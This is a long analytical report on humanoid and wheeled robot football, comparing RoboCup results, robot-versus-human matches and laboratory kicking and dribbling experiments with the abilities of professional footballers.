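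The method solves a real problem, but it depends on radio. If a message gets lost, two robots may calculate from different positions and head for the same place. Stone and colleagues proposed limiting communication between robots to sounds that people can hear. Under that rule, B-Human's robots would have to send their positions and votes by sound or rely on what each one sees. Because radio often fails at competitions, the software already combines messages with sightings of teammates. The robots don't share information about opponents, so each one tracks only those it has seen recently.

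### Balls in the air, falls and helpers

Hasselbring and colleagues, from the champion team B-Human, list better eleven-a-side play as future work, but "first and foremost, tracking and playing flying balls". Their robots predict where a ball will stop from its speed and the friction of the ground, which doesn't work for a ball in the air, such as a cross or a goal kick. A human team that could not deal with high balls would often concede from corners.

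Robots can already kick the ball into the air. In March 2026 organisers in Germany put safety nets round the field for the first time to catch high shots, according to HTWK Robots' *Kleine Operationen am Herzen, und dann sind die nächsten Roboter fit* (2026). In the August final in Beijing, HTWK Robots scored three times against B-Human, more than any other team had scored against B-Human's K1 robots that year. An HTWK team member credited much of this to long-range shots that flew into the net. A year earlier, Global Times had reported that a Tsinghua robot read the ball's path and dived to head it in. The leader of Mountain & Sea said such headers came from training, not luck. Even if that is right, a team would need far more than one well-timed header to be able to defend a corner.

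Match reports also describe many falls and human interventions. At the Beijing tournament in June 2025, staff carried several robots off on stretchers, although the robots were supposed to get up by themselves. Taipei Times said this added to the realism. In Incheon a year later, a robot barged into a goalkeeper and knocked it over, according to The Namibian's *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds in South Korea* (2026). Every robot froze when the referee shouted "stop", but team members were relaying such commands through software. The robots have to listen for the whistle themselves only at kick-offs and a few other restarts, and if they miss it, they get a radio signal ten seconds later.

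Robohub reports that referees in Incheon also showed a red card to a robot that had made two unsafe challenges. B-Human won while averaging 0.4 penalties a match, the fewest of any team there.

Robots also failed for reasons other than balance. Hamburg's robots kept mistaking their own silver feet for the ball until the team covered them with black tape. UT Austin's robots took free kicks by passing to teammates that were not on the field, and spent so long lining up shots that defenders had time to block them. UT Austin still finished fourth of 22. Nine of the 129 seeding matches across the three divisions ended 0–0, six of them in the Large Division. Some of these teams hardly scored against anyone, so their goalless draws may not reflect good defending, as such draws often do in human football.

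These accounts don't show whether falls and interventions are becoming rarer, because RoboCup's results list only goals. The record of unaided playing time that RoboCup proposed in 2020 would help show whether they are.

### What a robot team's score measures

B-Human's 9–0 win over Mountain & Sea in Incheon shows that B-Human was the better robot team, but not whether either could beat a team of ten-year-old children.

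Scores between robot teams also don't show whether robots in general are improving. The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every robot team's rating would not change any predictions for matches between them. If every team became twice as fast and accurate over the winter, next year's scores could look much like this year's. Hephaestus beat Mountain & Sea 5–3 in 2025 and 6–2 twice in 2026, but those scores alone don't show whether either team improved.

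Even a clear change in results can have more than one explanation. UT Austin lost to Mountain & Sea 9–0 in 2025, but only 1–0 and 3–1 in 2026. UT Austin may have improved a lot, Mountain & Sea may have got worse, or UT Austin may just have learned to defend against that opponent.

RoboCup could fix part of this cheaply. B-Human publishes its software, and its *Change Log 2026* (2026) confirms that the latest release runs on the K1 and T1. Someone could keep a set of K1s with the 2026 software unchanged and have each year's new champions play against it. If the 2027 champions beat that team 10–0 and the 2028 champions beat the 2027 software by as much, the league would have a record of progress from year to year, like the one chess had. The robots would have to play people to connect that record to human football.

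## Matches between robots and people

Robots have played football against people since at least 2007. At the end of a RoboCup tournament, the new Middle Size champions usually play a friendly match against the trustees, the researchers who govern RoboCup. These matches are a better guide than any league result to how far robots are from human players. But reports give a full score for only two matches against people, and the people eased off in one of them.

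### Robots on wheels

The robots in the trustees' match roll on wheels and have several abilities that no footballer has. Tech United, the team of Eindhoven University of Technology, has won the Middle Size title eight times. Tech United's *Annual report 2024* (2024) describes a robot with three driving motors and a top speed of 3.5 metres per second. A newer version, which also has motors to steer its wheels, reaches 5.5 metres per second and has about twice the acceleration. One camera gives the robot a view in every direction, which it uses to track the ball, the opponents and its own position. Another measures depth, which helps the robot follow a ball in the air and decide when to shoot. A mechanical kicker sends the ball at 12 metres per second, about 43 kilometres per hour.

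The robots can also hold the ball better than people can. Rotating rollers control its spin so that it practically sticks to the robot. According to *RoboCup-WM* (2010), a report by the German technology site heise online, Tech United planned to use this in that year's final by driving backwards towards the goal. The robot's body would hide the ball from the goalkeeper, who would react too late or not at all.

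The match is poor preparation for 2050 because these robots have wheels. Tech United writes that its wheeled robots "do not align with RoboCup's goal" of beating people with humanoids. The team has only recently started playing with humanoids. *Tech United robot soccer team in South Korea for RoboCup*, an article in the Eindhoven university magazine Cursor, reports that the team's humanoids went out in the preliminary rounds of a Beijing tournament in 2025, and that the team didn't expect to reach the final with them in Incheon.

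Still, the match is useful because robots on wheels don't have to balance. If they lose to amateurs even though they can also see behind themselves and share information by radio, football robots probably lack more than good legs. But part of the deficit may be physical, because the older robots' top speed of 3.5 metres per second is only a jogging pace and none of these robots can jump for a high ball.

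### How long the series has run

Peter Stone dates the first trustees' match to 2011, but there were at least three earlier ones. A photo caption in heise online's *RoboCup-WM* (2007) reports that five trustees played the new champions, the Tribots from Osnabrück, in Atlanta before the prize-giving, and that the robots "had no chance". heise online's *RoboCup-WM* (2009) already called the match the tournament's traditional ending. The trustees won that year's match in Graz, though they seemed to try a little harder than the last time.

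heise online still considered the 2010 match in Singapore more of a gag, because the people could easily trick the robots. But the Chinese team Water managed a shot at goal, and the people found the match slightly harder than in previous years. Stone may have been counting from the first match that the players took seriously.

It is unclear whether the trustees played in 2008. *RoboCup-WM 2008* (heise online, 2008) covers the final day in Suzhou at length but does not mention a match involving them.

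The table gives the known results. For years with no match report, it shows the Middle Size champions from RoboCup's list, since they would have been the robot team.

| Year | Place | Robot team | Human team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Atlanta | Tribots | Trustees | People won, no score found |
| 2008 | Suzhou | CAMBADA | Trustees, if they played | No score found |
| 2009 | Graz | RFC Stuttgart | Trustees | People won, no score found |
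| 2010 | Singapore | Water | Trustees | People on top, no score found |
| 2011 | Istanbul | Water | Trustees | No score found |
| 2012 | Mexico City | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
| 2013 | Eindhoven | Water | Trustees | No score found |
| 2014 | João Pessoa | Tech United | Trustees | Robots scored, final score not found |
| 2015 | Hefei | Water | Trustees | No score found |
| 2016 | Leipzig | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
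| 2017 | Nagoya | Water | Trustees | Match played, no score found |
| 2018 | Montreal | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
| 2019 | Sydney | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
| 2020–21 | None | None | None | No tournament in person |
| 2022 | Guimarães | Tech United | Vitória SC women | 4–4, robots won 4–3 on penalties |
| 2022 | Bangkok | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
| 2023 | Bordeaux | Tech United | Trustees | No score found |
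| 2024 | Eindhoven | Tech United | Trustees | People won 4–2 |
| 2025 | Probably Salvador | Hephaestus (humanoids) | Team including Alessandra Rossi | People won, no score found |
| 2026 | Incheon | Middle Size champions | Trustees, if they played | No report of a match found |

RoboCup didn't hold the Middle Size League in 2025 because too few teams registered. Tech United took its wheeled robots to Incheon in 2026 to compete in the league again, but it is not clear whether a trustees' match followed.

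### The goal of 2014

Robots scored their earliest reported goal in the series in João Pessoa, Brazil, in 2014. Ackerman (2014), a robotics journalist, thought the game was the most exciting of the tournament because it showed how robots compared with "moderately talented" people. *Soccer Playing Robots Score on Human Goalie* (2014), on the electronics hobbyist site Hackaday, interpreted that phrase as a kind way of saying that the human players weren't professionals.

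One Hackaday reader wrote that any goalkeeper aged seven or over would have caught the ball. Another, who had worked with the robots of the Portuguese team CAMBADA, replied that the robot had shot from about one metre away, whereas a goalkeeper in full-size football might face a shot from five or ten metres.

These two comments are hard to reconcile if the robot shot at full power. Tech United gives a shot speed of 12 metres per second for its robots in 2024. At that speed, a ball covers one metre in 0.08 seconds, while elite table tennis players need about 0.23 seconds to react. A goalkeeper could save such a shot from one metre only by already standing in the right place. If a seven-year-old could have caught the ball, the shot must have been much softer. The goal shows that a robot could get into a very good position against people, but it is weak evidence that robots could beat a competent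 goalkeeper from a normal distance.

It may not have been the first time a robot scored against a person, either. The Future of Things' *A look back at RoboCup 2007* describes a shooting exercise in which robots had to score as often as they could against a human goalkeeper, with no defenders to get past.

### The trustees' win in Eindhoven

The best-documented trustees' match took place in Eindhoven in 2024. Tech United had just won the final 6–1 against the Chinese team BigHeroX. The trustees then beat Tech United's robots 4–2. *Eindhoven Tech United soccer robots are world champions*, an article on the local news site IO+, called it a comfortable win. The robots had pressed high, challenging the trustees far up the pitch instead of waiting near their own goal.

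Tech United's robots scored with 71 of their 101 attempts at goal during the tournament. They were the best wheeled team in the world, but they still lost to a team of academics. A high scoring rate against robots is evidently a poor guide to how a team will do against people.

One cause may have been how the robots planned their movements. Tech United's older software calculated the best path to a destination and started again whenever an obstacle got in the way, which made the robot slow down and then speed up. A person who kept changing direction could have caused this repeatedly. In 2024 the team developed a replacement that sends the robot to a temporary target it can reach without a collision, then on to its destination. Tech United demonstrated the new planner in a separate challenge at the tournament, so the robots may already have used it against the trustees.

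The robots' vision may have been another cause. Until 2024 they used a depth camera to find the ball by its colour. The team then replaced this method with a neural network, and noted that similar networks could detect people, which would let the robots play with a human teammate. This suggests that the robots didn't yet distinguish people from other obstacles. If so, they couldn't have used a person's hips or eyes to guess which way that person would turn.

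The score alone doesn't prove that the trustees were better. If two equal teams each average three goals a match and goals come at random, a given team will win by two or more goals in about 26% of matches. The earlier results add only a little evidence. If 2010 counts as a win for the people, the trustees won all four of their matches with a known winner, but they would have had a one in sixteen chance of doing so even if the sides had been equal each time. The descriptions of how easily people tricked the robots are better evidence than the results.

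### The draw with Vitória SC

In 2022 Tech United's robots drew 4–4 with professional footballers and won the penalty shoot-out. The match took place in Guimarães, Portugal, a few weeks before that year's RoboCup. According to Tech United, its robots won the European title by beating another Eindhoven team, VDL Robot Sports, 13–1, and then played five women from the local professional club, Vitória SC.

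The women scored the first three goals, using combinations that the robots struggled to defend. They then gave the robots more space "to also show their abilities". The robots scored four goals to the women's one from then on, and the match ended 4–4. The robots won the shoot-out, scoring four of their five penalties to the women's three. Tech United called the match a milestone in RoboCup's history but acknowledged that the women hadn't played at full power.

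The women probably tried to win only at the start, when they scored three goals without reply, and then let the robots play. The result therefore doesn't mean that wheeled robots had caught up with professionals. The robots still showed some skill, because they had to pass, find space and finish, but the match doesn't show how often they would have managed this against opponents who were trying to stop them.

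The shoot-out was fairer in one respect because the women had less opportunity to give the robots space. But penalties suit a machine that has practised them intensively, as Tech United's had. The ball isn't moving, no defender interferes, and a robot can repeat the same kick with little variation. The human goalkeeper also faced an unfamiliar opponent with no run-up or standing leg to read.

Five penalties per side are also too few to show which team was better at them. The 95% confidence interval for a team's true success rate is 28% to 99% if it scores four out of five, and 15% to 95% if it scores three, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

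The 2024 match against a team of trustees in Eindhoven is perhaps the clearest reason to doubt that Tech United's robots were as good as the professional footballers they drew with in 2022. If they had been, they should have beaten the trustees easily, but they did not. The robots could have got worse, or the trustees could have been exceptionally good, but it is far more likely that the professionals had held back.

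Tech United also let volunteers try to save the robots' penalties at the opening ceremony in Guimarães. One was Nelson Felgueiras, who was responsible for sport in the city. The team gave 40 demonstrations in 2024 with its football robots and a four-legged robot, including one in which the football robots showed their skills to a player from the Dutch club PSV. If Tech United had recorded every penalty and each goalkeeper's age and experience, it might now have better evidence than all the trustees' matches together provide.

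### Humanoids against people

In 2025, the adult-size humanoid champions also played people, losing to a team that included Alessandra Rossi. There were no Middle Size champions that year, so the humanoids probably took their place in the trustees' match.

The conditions of that match are mostly unknown. If the champions used their league robots, which are about as tall as a six-year-old, the adults had much longer legs, could see over the robots and could probably kick the ball over them. It would then be unsurprising for the robots to lose, even with excellent software. Children of the same height would have been a more informative opponent.

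In 2024 Rossi and colleagues described human-sized robots as so unstable and fragile that a handler had to walk behind each one to catch it. In a match against people, three robots would therefore bring three handlers onto the pitch. Opponents would also hesitate to challenge a heavy machine that might topple onto them, which could help the robots keep the ball. Newer robots can get up by themselves, so they have less need of handlers.

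### Is there a trend?

The reports seem to show steady progress. The robots had no chance in 2007, made the trustees work a little harder in 2009, had a shot at goal in 2010, scored in 2014 and scored twice in 2024. Robots surely improved over those years. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2017) praised the accuracy of both Water and Tech United in passing and shooting.

It is much harder to tell how much the robots improved against people. The same reporter covered the 2007, 2009 and 2010 matches for heise online, so those comparisons are more consistent, but they are still impressions. The group of trustees also changes, and any who played in both 2007 and 2024 were 17 years older by the second match. Robots that hadn't improved at all might have got better results simply because their opponents had slowed down.

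The small field probably also helps the robots. In 2010 and 2017 it measured 18 by 12 metres, about a thirty-third of the area of a standard football pitch. With five players on each side, each player has about 22 square metres, compared with about 325 in a full-size match. Slow players have less ground to cover. A ball kicked at 12 metres per second would travel the length of the field in about 1.5 seconds if it didn't slow down, so a robot can threaten the goal from almost anywhere. On a full-size pitch, people could pass the ball into large open spaces and outrun the robots to it.

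The lack of normal physical contact could help either side. People can't safely shoulder a 40-kilogram robot off the ball, so the robot can keep possession more easily. But a robot that avoids people will lose the ball to anyone willing to run at it.

It is unclear how hard either side played. The women of Vitória SC held back, and the trustees may well have done the same when they were winning easily, since a close match is more fun for the crowd. The robots may not always have played at full power either. IO+ reports that teams can turn down their robots' speed and aggressiveness at half-time, for instance after a yellow card, and a careful team might do this before a match against its own trustees. Apart from any such reduction, most of these distortions make the robots look better than they are, so the real gap in 2024 was probably larger than two goals.

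The series in its present form will end with the last Middle Size competition in 2027. Results from before and after the switch to humanoids won't be comparable unless both kinds of robot play the same people at least once. RoboCup could arrange this in 2027 by having one human team play the wheeled champions and the humanoid champions on the same field, a few hours apart.

### A graded test

A better test would have robots play human teams at the same set of levels every year. The levels could start with an under-10 club team and rise through under-12s, under-14s and so on to adult amateurs, semi-professionals and professionals. The players would change as they grew up, but each team's age group and league standard would stay the same. The field, ball, match length and contact rules would also have to stay the same, even when RoboCup changed them for its own leagues.

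The robots would start against a team they could probably beat and move up through the levels until they lost most of their matches. They could skip the other levels, because a rating requires opponents of similar strength.

If the robots take 15 of the 20 available points in 20 matches against under-10s, they are 400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) = 191 rating points stronger under the Elo formula. If they then take only 5 of 20 points against under-12s, they are 191 points weaker. The under-12s should therefore be 382 points stronger than the under-10s, and should take about 90% of the points in matches between them.

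The organisers should check this by having the children's teams play each other on the same field. If the under-12s took 99% of the points instead, the Elo formula would not describe the robots' matches well. The robots might, for example, be unusually good against small goalkeepers or unusually bad against players who pass quickly. A single rating would then mislead forecasters, who would need to know which weakness stopped the robots from moving up.

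Twenty matches would give a rough but usable estimate of the rating difference between robot and human teams. When the two sides are about equal, the standard error is at most about 78 points after 20 matches and about 35 after 100. At 20 minutes each, 20 matches take less than seven hours of play. A host city could provide enough local teams, and the robots could play over several days to leave time for repairs.

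Getting people to play at full effort may be harder. Prize money for winning would help with adults, and tracking devices could measure whether players ran as far and as fast as in their usual matches. In Guimarães, such data might have shown when the women eased off. The robot teams would also have to publish their speed settings. People should play the robots several times, with early and late results reported separately, because footballers who have never played against robots may lose at first and then discover that the robots always give way or can't deal with a bouncing ball.

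Safety limits how soon the test could include normal tackling. Children should play only against small, light robots. At first, the organisers could ban challenges on a player who has the ball. Later, they could add a second series of tests that allows more contact and continue the first series unchanged, so that the effects of the new rules aren't mistaken for changes in the robots.

At first, such a test would measure only how well robots play small-sided games. A team that drew with adult amateurs at five a side might be helpless at eleven a side on a full pitch, where running speed and endurance matter more. But after several years, the test would give forecasters their first record of which human football teams robots could beat and how quickly the robots were improving.

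## Laboratory experiments on single football skills

A match result depends on a robot's kicking, balance, vision, teammates and luck. In a laboratory, researchers can isolate one skill, repeat it many times and measure it in metres and seconds. People can be measured in the same units, so these experiments allow a comparison with professionals that league scores don't. However, the robot usually performs the skill without another player competing for the ball.

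### Google DeepMind's one-against-one players

*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind taught small humanoids to play football one against one. They used the Robotis OP3, which is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motor-driven joints. The pitch measured 5 by 4 metres.

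The team used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error, and most later experiments follow the same steps. They built a copy of the robot and the pitch in a physics simulator, where a robot can fall thousands of times without breaking. Forty times a second, the network received the joint angles, the robot's tilt and the positions of the ball, the opponent and the goals. From these it calculated a target angle for each joint.

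At each step a formula gave the simulated robot a reward, a number that rose when it scored or moved forward and fell when it strained its knees. Training gradually adjusts the network to increase the expected total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A more recent kicking experiment used 50 steps a second and γ = 0.99, which made a goal one second away worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of an immediate one.

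No simulator matches reality exactly, so Haarnoja and colleagues varied the simulated physics at random and gave the robot unexpected pushes. A network that copes with all these variants has a good chance of coping with the real robot, which is one more variant. The team then copied the network onto the real OP3 without further training. Later teams have also varied the friction of the ground, the mass of the ball and the delay in the motors.

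Rewards can have unintended results. When the team trained the whole game at once, the robot either rolled on the ground or stood upright and never learned to score. So they trained getting up and scoring separately, combined the two in a single network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. They compared the result with the ready-made movements available for the OP3:

| Skill | Ready-made | Learned |
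|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 41° per second | 163° per second |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s |
| Ball speed, kick from standing | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s |
| Ball speed, kick with run-up | Not tested | 2.77 m/s |

The ready-made movements were easy to beat. Haarnoja and colleagues cite earlier work in which better-tuned controllers, of the kind top RoboCup teams used, reached 0.45 metres per second. Compared with those controllers, the gain in walking speed is about a quarter. The true gain may be larger, because those controllers ran only in simulation, with unrealistically strong motors.

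In the main test, the robot had to get up and score within ten seconds. It scored 35 times out of 50 in simulation and 29 out of 50 in the real world. It had also learned tactics that nobody had programmed. For example, when a stationary opponent had the ball, the robot first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, then went for the ball.

Fourteen cameras around the pitch tracked the ball, so the robot didn't have to find it. The hip joints worked loose, and a battery charge lasted only five to ten minutes, so a 90-minute match would take 9 to 18 charges. Even at its improved speed, the robot took nearly nine seconds to walk the length of the five-metre pitch. The experiment showed that a real humanoid could learn to combine football skills, but at a level far below any human player's.

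### Kicking with and without learning

Other researchers had more trouble moving a network from the simulator to a real robot. In *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, a University of Toronto thesis from the same month as DeepMind's paper, Spraggett (2023) reported a kick that worked well in simulation but failed on the real robot. Spraggett wrote that no Humanoid League team had yet managed to use reinforcement learning for such skills on a physical robot. Three years later, B-Human was winning tournaments with skills learned this way.

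A simulator supplies the ball's exact position, but a robot's camera produces positions with errors, delays and gaps. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin addressed this problem in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*. They trained a "teacher" network to kick using exact positions, then trained a "student" network to imitate it using positions with camera-like flaws. The student scored with 52.3% of its simulated shots at first, and with 79.5% after further practice under these conditions. A real Booster T1, relying on its own sensors, scored with 10 of 15 shots. With so few shots, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 88%, so the lower scoring rate than in simulation may be due to chance.

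The same researchers report a kick accuracy of 0.956 in simulation. This number is the cosine of the angle between the ball's path and the line to the goal, so it corresponds to an angle of 17 degrees. From the penalty spot, 11 metres out, a shot 17 degrees off line misses its target by 3.4 metres. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of measure in *RoboNaldo*, pointing out that a score above 0.9 in *Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) can still mean an error of 2.4 metres from five metres away.

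Zhong and colleagues instead measured how close each shot came to a chosen point, and they ran the largest test of real kicks. They used a 35-kilogram Unitree G1 robot. Training with rewards alone produced almost no usable kicks, so they first had the network imitate one human kick from a video. They then added rewards for hitting a target from different ball positions, and finally taught the network to meet a moving ball.

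The robot attempted 136 free kicks from three metres away and sent the ball off properly in 124 of them. Those 124 shots missed the target point by an average of 0.73 metres. If the error grows in proportion to distance, the average miss from the penalty spot would be about 2.7 metres. A full-size goal is 7.32 metres wide, so a robot aiming at the middle would often hit the goal but could not reliably pick a corner.

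The fastest shot reached 13.10 metres per second. According to Zhong and colleagues, that is 59% of the speed of men's shots in open play at the European Championships, and 71% of women's. This comparison overstates the robot's usual shot speed, because its average shot travelled at 7.42 metres per second, about a third of the men's speed.

The robot did worse with a moving ball. People passed to it 27 times, and it launched 20 shots, 14 of which came within a metre of the target. That is 52% of all attempts, compared with 74% for free kicks. It fell in three of the 27 attempts but in none of the 136 free kicks. The foot touches the ball for only about a fiftieth of a second, roughly the time between two of the network's commands, so the robot has to get the timing right before contact. A hand-written rule decided when to start each kick.

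All the sensors were on the robot, but the ball and target were made easier to detect with a reflective surface on the ball and printed markers on the target. The robot also used lidar, which RoboCup forbids.

UCLA's ARTEMIS robot can kick well without learning how, because its engineers calculated the movement. Wang and colleagues report that the software records the ball's position when the kicking foot leaves the ground, then bends the foot's path so that it passes through the ball in mid-swing, when the leg is moving fastest. In 50 test shots aimed at the centre of the goal, with the robot using its own camera, 42 went in and 46 stayed within 15 degrees of the intended direction. The foot moved at up to 3.2 metres per second, but Wang and colleagues don't give the ball's speed.

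Of the learned kicks, B-Human's has the best record in matches. *Team Description for RoboCup 2026* (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sends the ball at up to 10 metres per second and lifts it up to a metre. In training, the robot started at any distance from the ball, walked up to and around it, and had to kick it in a given direction at a given speed. The team had to work around faults in the simulator, which handled floor friction incorrectly. B-Human's *RL Walking and Kicking* adds that the software can also request the hardest or the quickest possible kick, and that a second network makes gentler kicks for kick-offs and free kicks of up to five metres. The page warns users not to lift the robot while either network is running, presumably because the training never included a robot hanging in the air.

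*A modular ball kicking behavior with reinforcement learning* (Reichenberg and Frese, 2026), a paper for the 2026 RoboCup symposium, describes the kicking method. B-Human's description and documentation give no success rate, so the team's match results are better evidence for the kick than any controlled test.

| Experiment | Robot | Real attempts | Result | Ball speed | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
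| Haarnoja and colleagues, get up and shoot | OP3 | 50 | 58% scored | Up to 3.4 m/s in a separate test | External cameras |
| Wang and colleagues | ARTEMIS | 50 | 84% scored | Not given | On board |
| *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* | Booster T1 | 15 | 67% scored | Up to 4.1 m/s in simulation | On board |
| Zhong and colleagues, free kicks | Unitree G1 | 136 | 74% within 1 m | Average 7.4 m/s | On board, reflective ball |
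| Zhong and colleagues, moving ball | Unitree G1 | 27 | 52% within 1 m | Average 7.1 m/s | On board, reflective ball |
| Röfer and colleagues | Booster K1 and T1 | Not given | Not given | Up to 10 m/s | On board |

The success rates aren't comparable, because the distances and targets differ. The ball speeds are easier to compare, and they have increased severalfold since 2023, partly because the robots are bigger.

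### First touch and dribbling

Footballers spend far more time receiving the ball and moving with it than shooting. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, trained a single network to move, dribble, trap a pass and kick, using about two and a half hours of recorded human football movements. They tested each skill 20 times on a real G1, with external cameras tracking the ball, and compared the results with simulation:

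| Measurement | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking: error in direction | 4° | 10° |
| Kicking: error in ball speed | 8% | 47% |
| Dribbling: time to respond to a new command | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Trapping: time to stop the ball | 0.8 s | 1.8 s |
| Trapping: distance the ball rolled after contact | 0.31 m | 1.07 m |

The trapping results are the furthest from professional standard. A defender running at 8 metres per second would cover about 14 metres in the 1.8 seconds the robot needed to control a pass. The ball also rolled more than a metre from the first touch, where an opponent could easily reach it.

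To find the cause, Shao and colleagues measured how the real ball bounced and rolled, but both values were within the range they had used in training. Their best explanation is that the simulated ball was rigid, whereas a real one squashes when a foot hits it. *Banana Kick* (2026) describes training with a simulated ball that is as springy as a real one, and with the air forces that make a spinning ball curve. Better simulation may therefore close some of the gap without changing the robot.

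### Goalkeeping and balls in the air

Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 humanoid goalkeeper among earlier systems, but league teams have made less progress. In March 2026, UT Austin Villa (2026) still listed goalkeeping among the skills it planned to train. Röfer and colleagues wanted their robots to track airborne balls by RoboCup 2026 but did not manage it.

Robot football software currently assumes that the ball stays on the ground. B-Human's kicking network always receives zero as the ball's height, so it cannot time a volley. The ARTEMIS software rejects any ball detection more than 30 centimetres above the ground as an error. These simplifications were sensible when opponents couldn't kick the ball into the air, but some opponents now can.

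A goalkeeper also needs frequent updates on the ball's position. The T1 in the Texas experiment received one about ten times a second, and a shot at 10 metres per second would travel about a metre between updates. B-Human's ball detector runs 60 times a second, which reduces that distance to about 17 centimetres.

### The penalty contest in Shanghai

On 24 and 25 June 2026, eight humanoids or teams of humanoids competed in a penalty contest at a telecommunications fair in Shanghai, taking turns as shooter and goalkeeper. The format copied the World Cup, from group matches to a final. According to Xinhua's *科技盛会上的人形机器人“世界杯”* (2026), the robots took their penalties autonomously. Some shots rolled towards the referee at the side of the pitch and others narrowly missed the post. One robot tripped over the ball and got up slowly.

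Li Lei, head of a robotics company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that a robot might rival a professional at kicking a ball. In a match, Li added, it would have to observe and decide countless times, which was still a great challenge.

Li is right about matches, but the measurements don't yet support the remark about kicking. The fastest kick measured above was much slower than a professional's, and the robot that made it missed by an average of 0.73 metres from three metres away. A larger robot may do better, but the contest doesn't show whether it can, because Xinhua reports no success rate or ball speed.

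### Why good skills fail in sequence

Suppose an attack requires a robot to find the ball, run to it, trap it, turn and shoot, and the robot succeeds at each of these 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole sequence 59% of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To complete it 90% of the time, the robot would have to succeed at each skill about 98% of the time.

Independence is usually too optimistic, because a skill that barely succeeds leaves a bad starting position for the next. Shao and colleagues measured this in simulation. They saved the position of the robot and the ball at the end of one skill and started the next skill from there. Their figures can be combined into an attack in which the robot runs, traps a pass, dribbles and shoots:

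| Skill | Success from a standard start | Success straight after the previous skill |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 100% | 100% (first skill) |
| Trap | 83.1% | 58.5% |
| Dribble | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Kick | 97.0% | 87.5% |
| All four | 72% | 45% |

The attack's estimated success rate is 72% when the skills are tested separately, but only 45% when each skill starts where the last one ended. Most of the drop comes from trapping, because a running robot is often badly placed to stop a pass.

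Shao and colleagues tried to prevent such losses by starting some training attempts from the end positions of other skills. This raised the success rate for kicking after a dribble from 78.0% to 87.5%. But the version without this training was better at trapping, and the estimated success rate for the whole attack is 45% for both versions. Improving one skill can weaken another, especially when a single network has to learn them all.

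The researchers also made the task easier by telling the simulated robot which skill to use. In a match, the software has to choose. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (2024) describes a team that trained four behaviours separately and used hand-written rules to switch between them during games. B-Human also still programs its team play by hand. In DeepMind's early two-against-two experiments, the robots learned to leave the ball to a closer teammate, but they moved less nimbly.

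Opponents make every skill less reliable. In *Dueling Behavior Leveraging Advanced Motion Control for the NAO Robot*, Reichenberg and Röfer (2026) attribute B-Human's five years of unbroken wins in the Standard Platform League to its skill in one-on-one fights for the ball. Yet most of the kicking experiments had no opponent. ARTEMIS shoots well but has trouble detecting other robots. On a set of deliberately difficult images, its main vision system found 90% of the balls but only 37% of the robots, and about two thirds of its robot detections were false. Its engineers added a separate depth-based system to detect obstacles at close range, because robots that got entangled often fell or received penalties.

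Physical contact can also be harder than anything a robot met in training. Zhong and colleagues gave their simulated robot random shoves that changed its horizontal speed by at most about 0.7 metres per second. If a 76-kilogram footballer ran into the 35-kilogram robot at 2 metres per second, little more than walking pace, and the two moved on together, the robot's speed would change by 2 × 76 / (76 + 35) = 1.4 metres per second, twice the training maximum.

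Wear adds to the problem over a match. Researchers can recharge a robot and tighten its joints between laboratory trials, but in the 80th minute of a match it has to kick with the charge it has left and joints that may have loosened. Training can reduce the strain on both. The Texas researchers set a limit on jerky and wasteful movement instead of just subtracting points for it, and their simulated robot used less than half as much power near the ball while scoring more often.

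Professional players also lose the ball many times in every match. To win, robots need only a higher success rate than their opponents under the same pressure, not 98% at every skill. Measuring that rate would require tests in which a person tries to win the ball while the robot traps, dribbles and shoots.

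## The physical gap to professional players and the pace needed to close it

Physical abilities such as running speed and endurance allow the most direct comparison between robots and professionals. The human values below are rounded, typical figures for men in the top leagues, whose clubs track players with cameras and satellite receivers. They vary by position and tracking system. The average shot speed is inferred from Zhong and colleagues' comparison with the European Championships, and the pitch and match length follow FIFA's rules.

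The robot values are from 2026. They fill two columns because engineers built the record-breaking runners for races, not for football.

| Measure | Professional player | Football robots | Racing robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 9–10 m/s | 2 m/s (K1), over 3 m/s (T2) | 14.5 m/s |
| First 10 m from standing | About 1.8 s | Not published | Roughly 2 s (estimate) |
| Turning | Half-turn in under 1 s | 120° per second, so 1.5 s for a half-turn | Not published |
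| Ball speed | About 22 m/s on average, over 30 m/s for the hardest shots | Up to 10 m/s in the league, 13.1 m/s in a laboratory | None |
| Distance run | 10–12 km a match | At most 2.4 km in 20 minutes (K1) | 21.1 km in 50 min 26 s |
| Time on one charge | 90 minutes with a break | 30 or 80 minutes at a slow walk (K1), 45–60 minutes in play (T1) | Not published |
| Getting up after a fall | 1–2 s | Without help, time not published | Staff carried some off the track |
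| Match length | 90 minutes | 20 minutes, or 30 in Beijing | None |
| Playing area | 105 × 68 m, or 7,140 m² | 54–308 m² | Track or road |

The league's equipment is closer to full size than its fields are. According to B-Human's *RoboCup 2026*, teams already play with the World Cup ball, the Adidas Trionda, though the rules call for smaller balls in the lower divisions. The largest goal in RoboCup's 2026 rules measures 3 by 2 metres, about a third the area of a full-size goal.

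### One robot, several speeds

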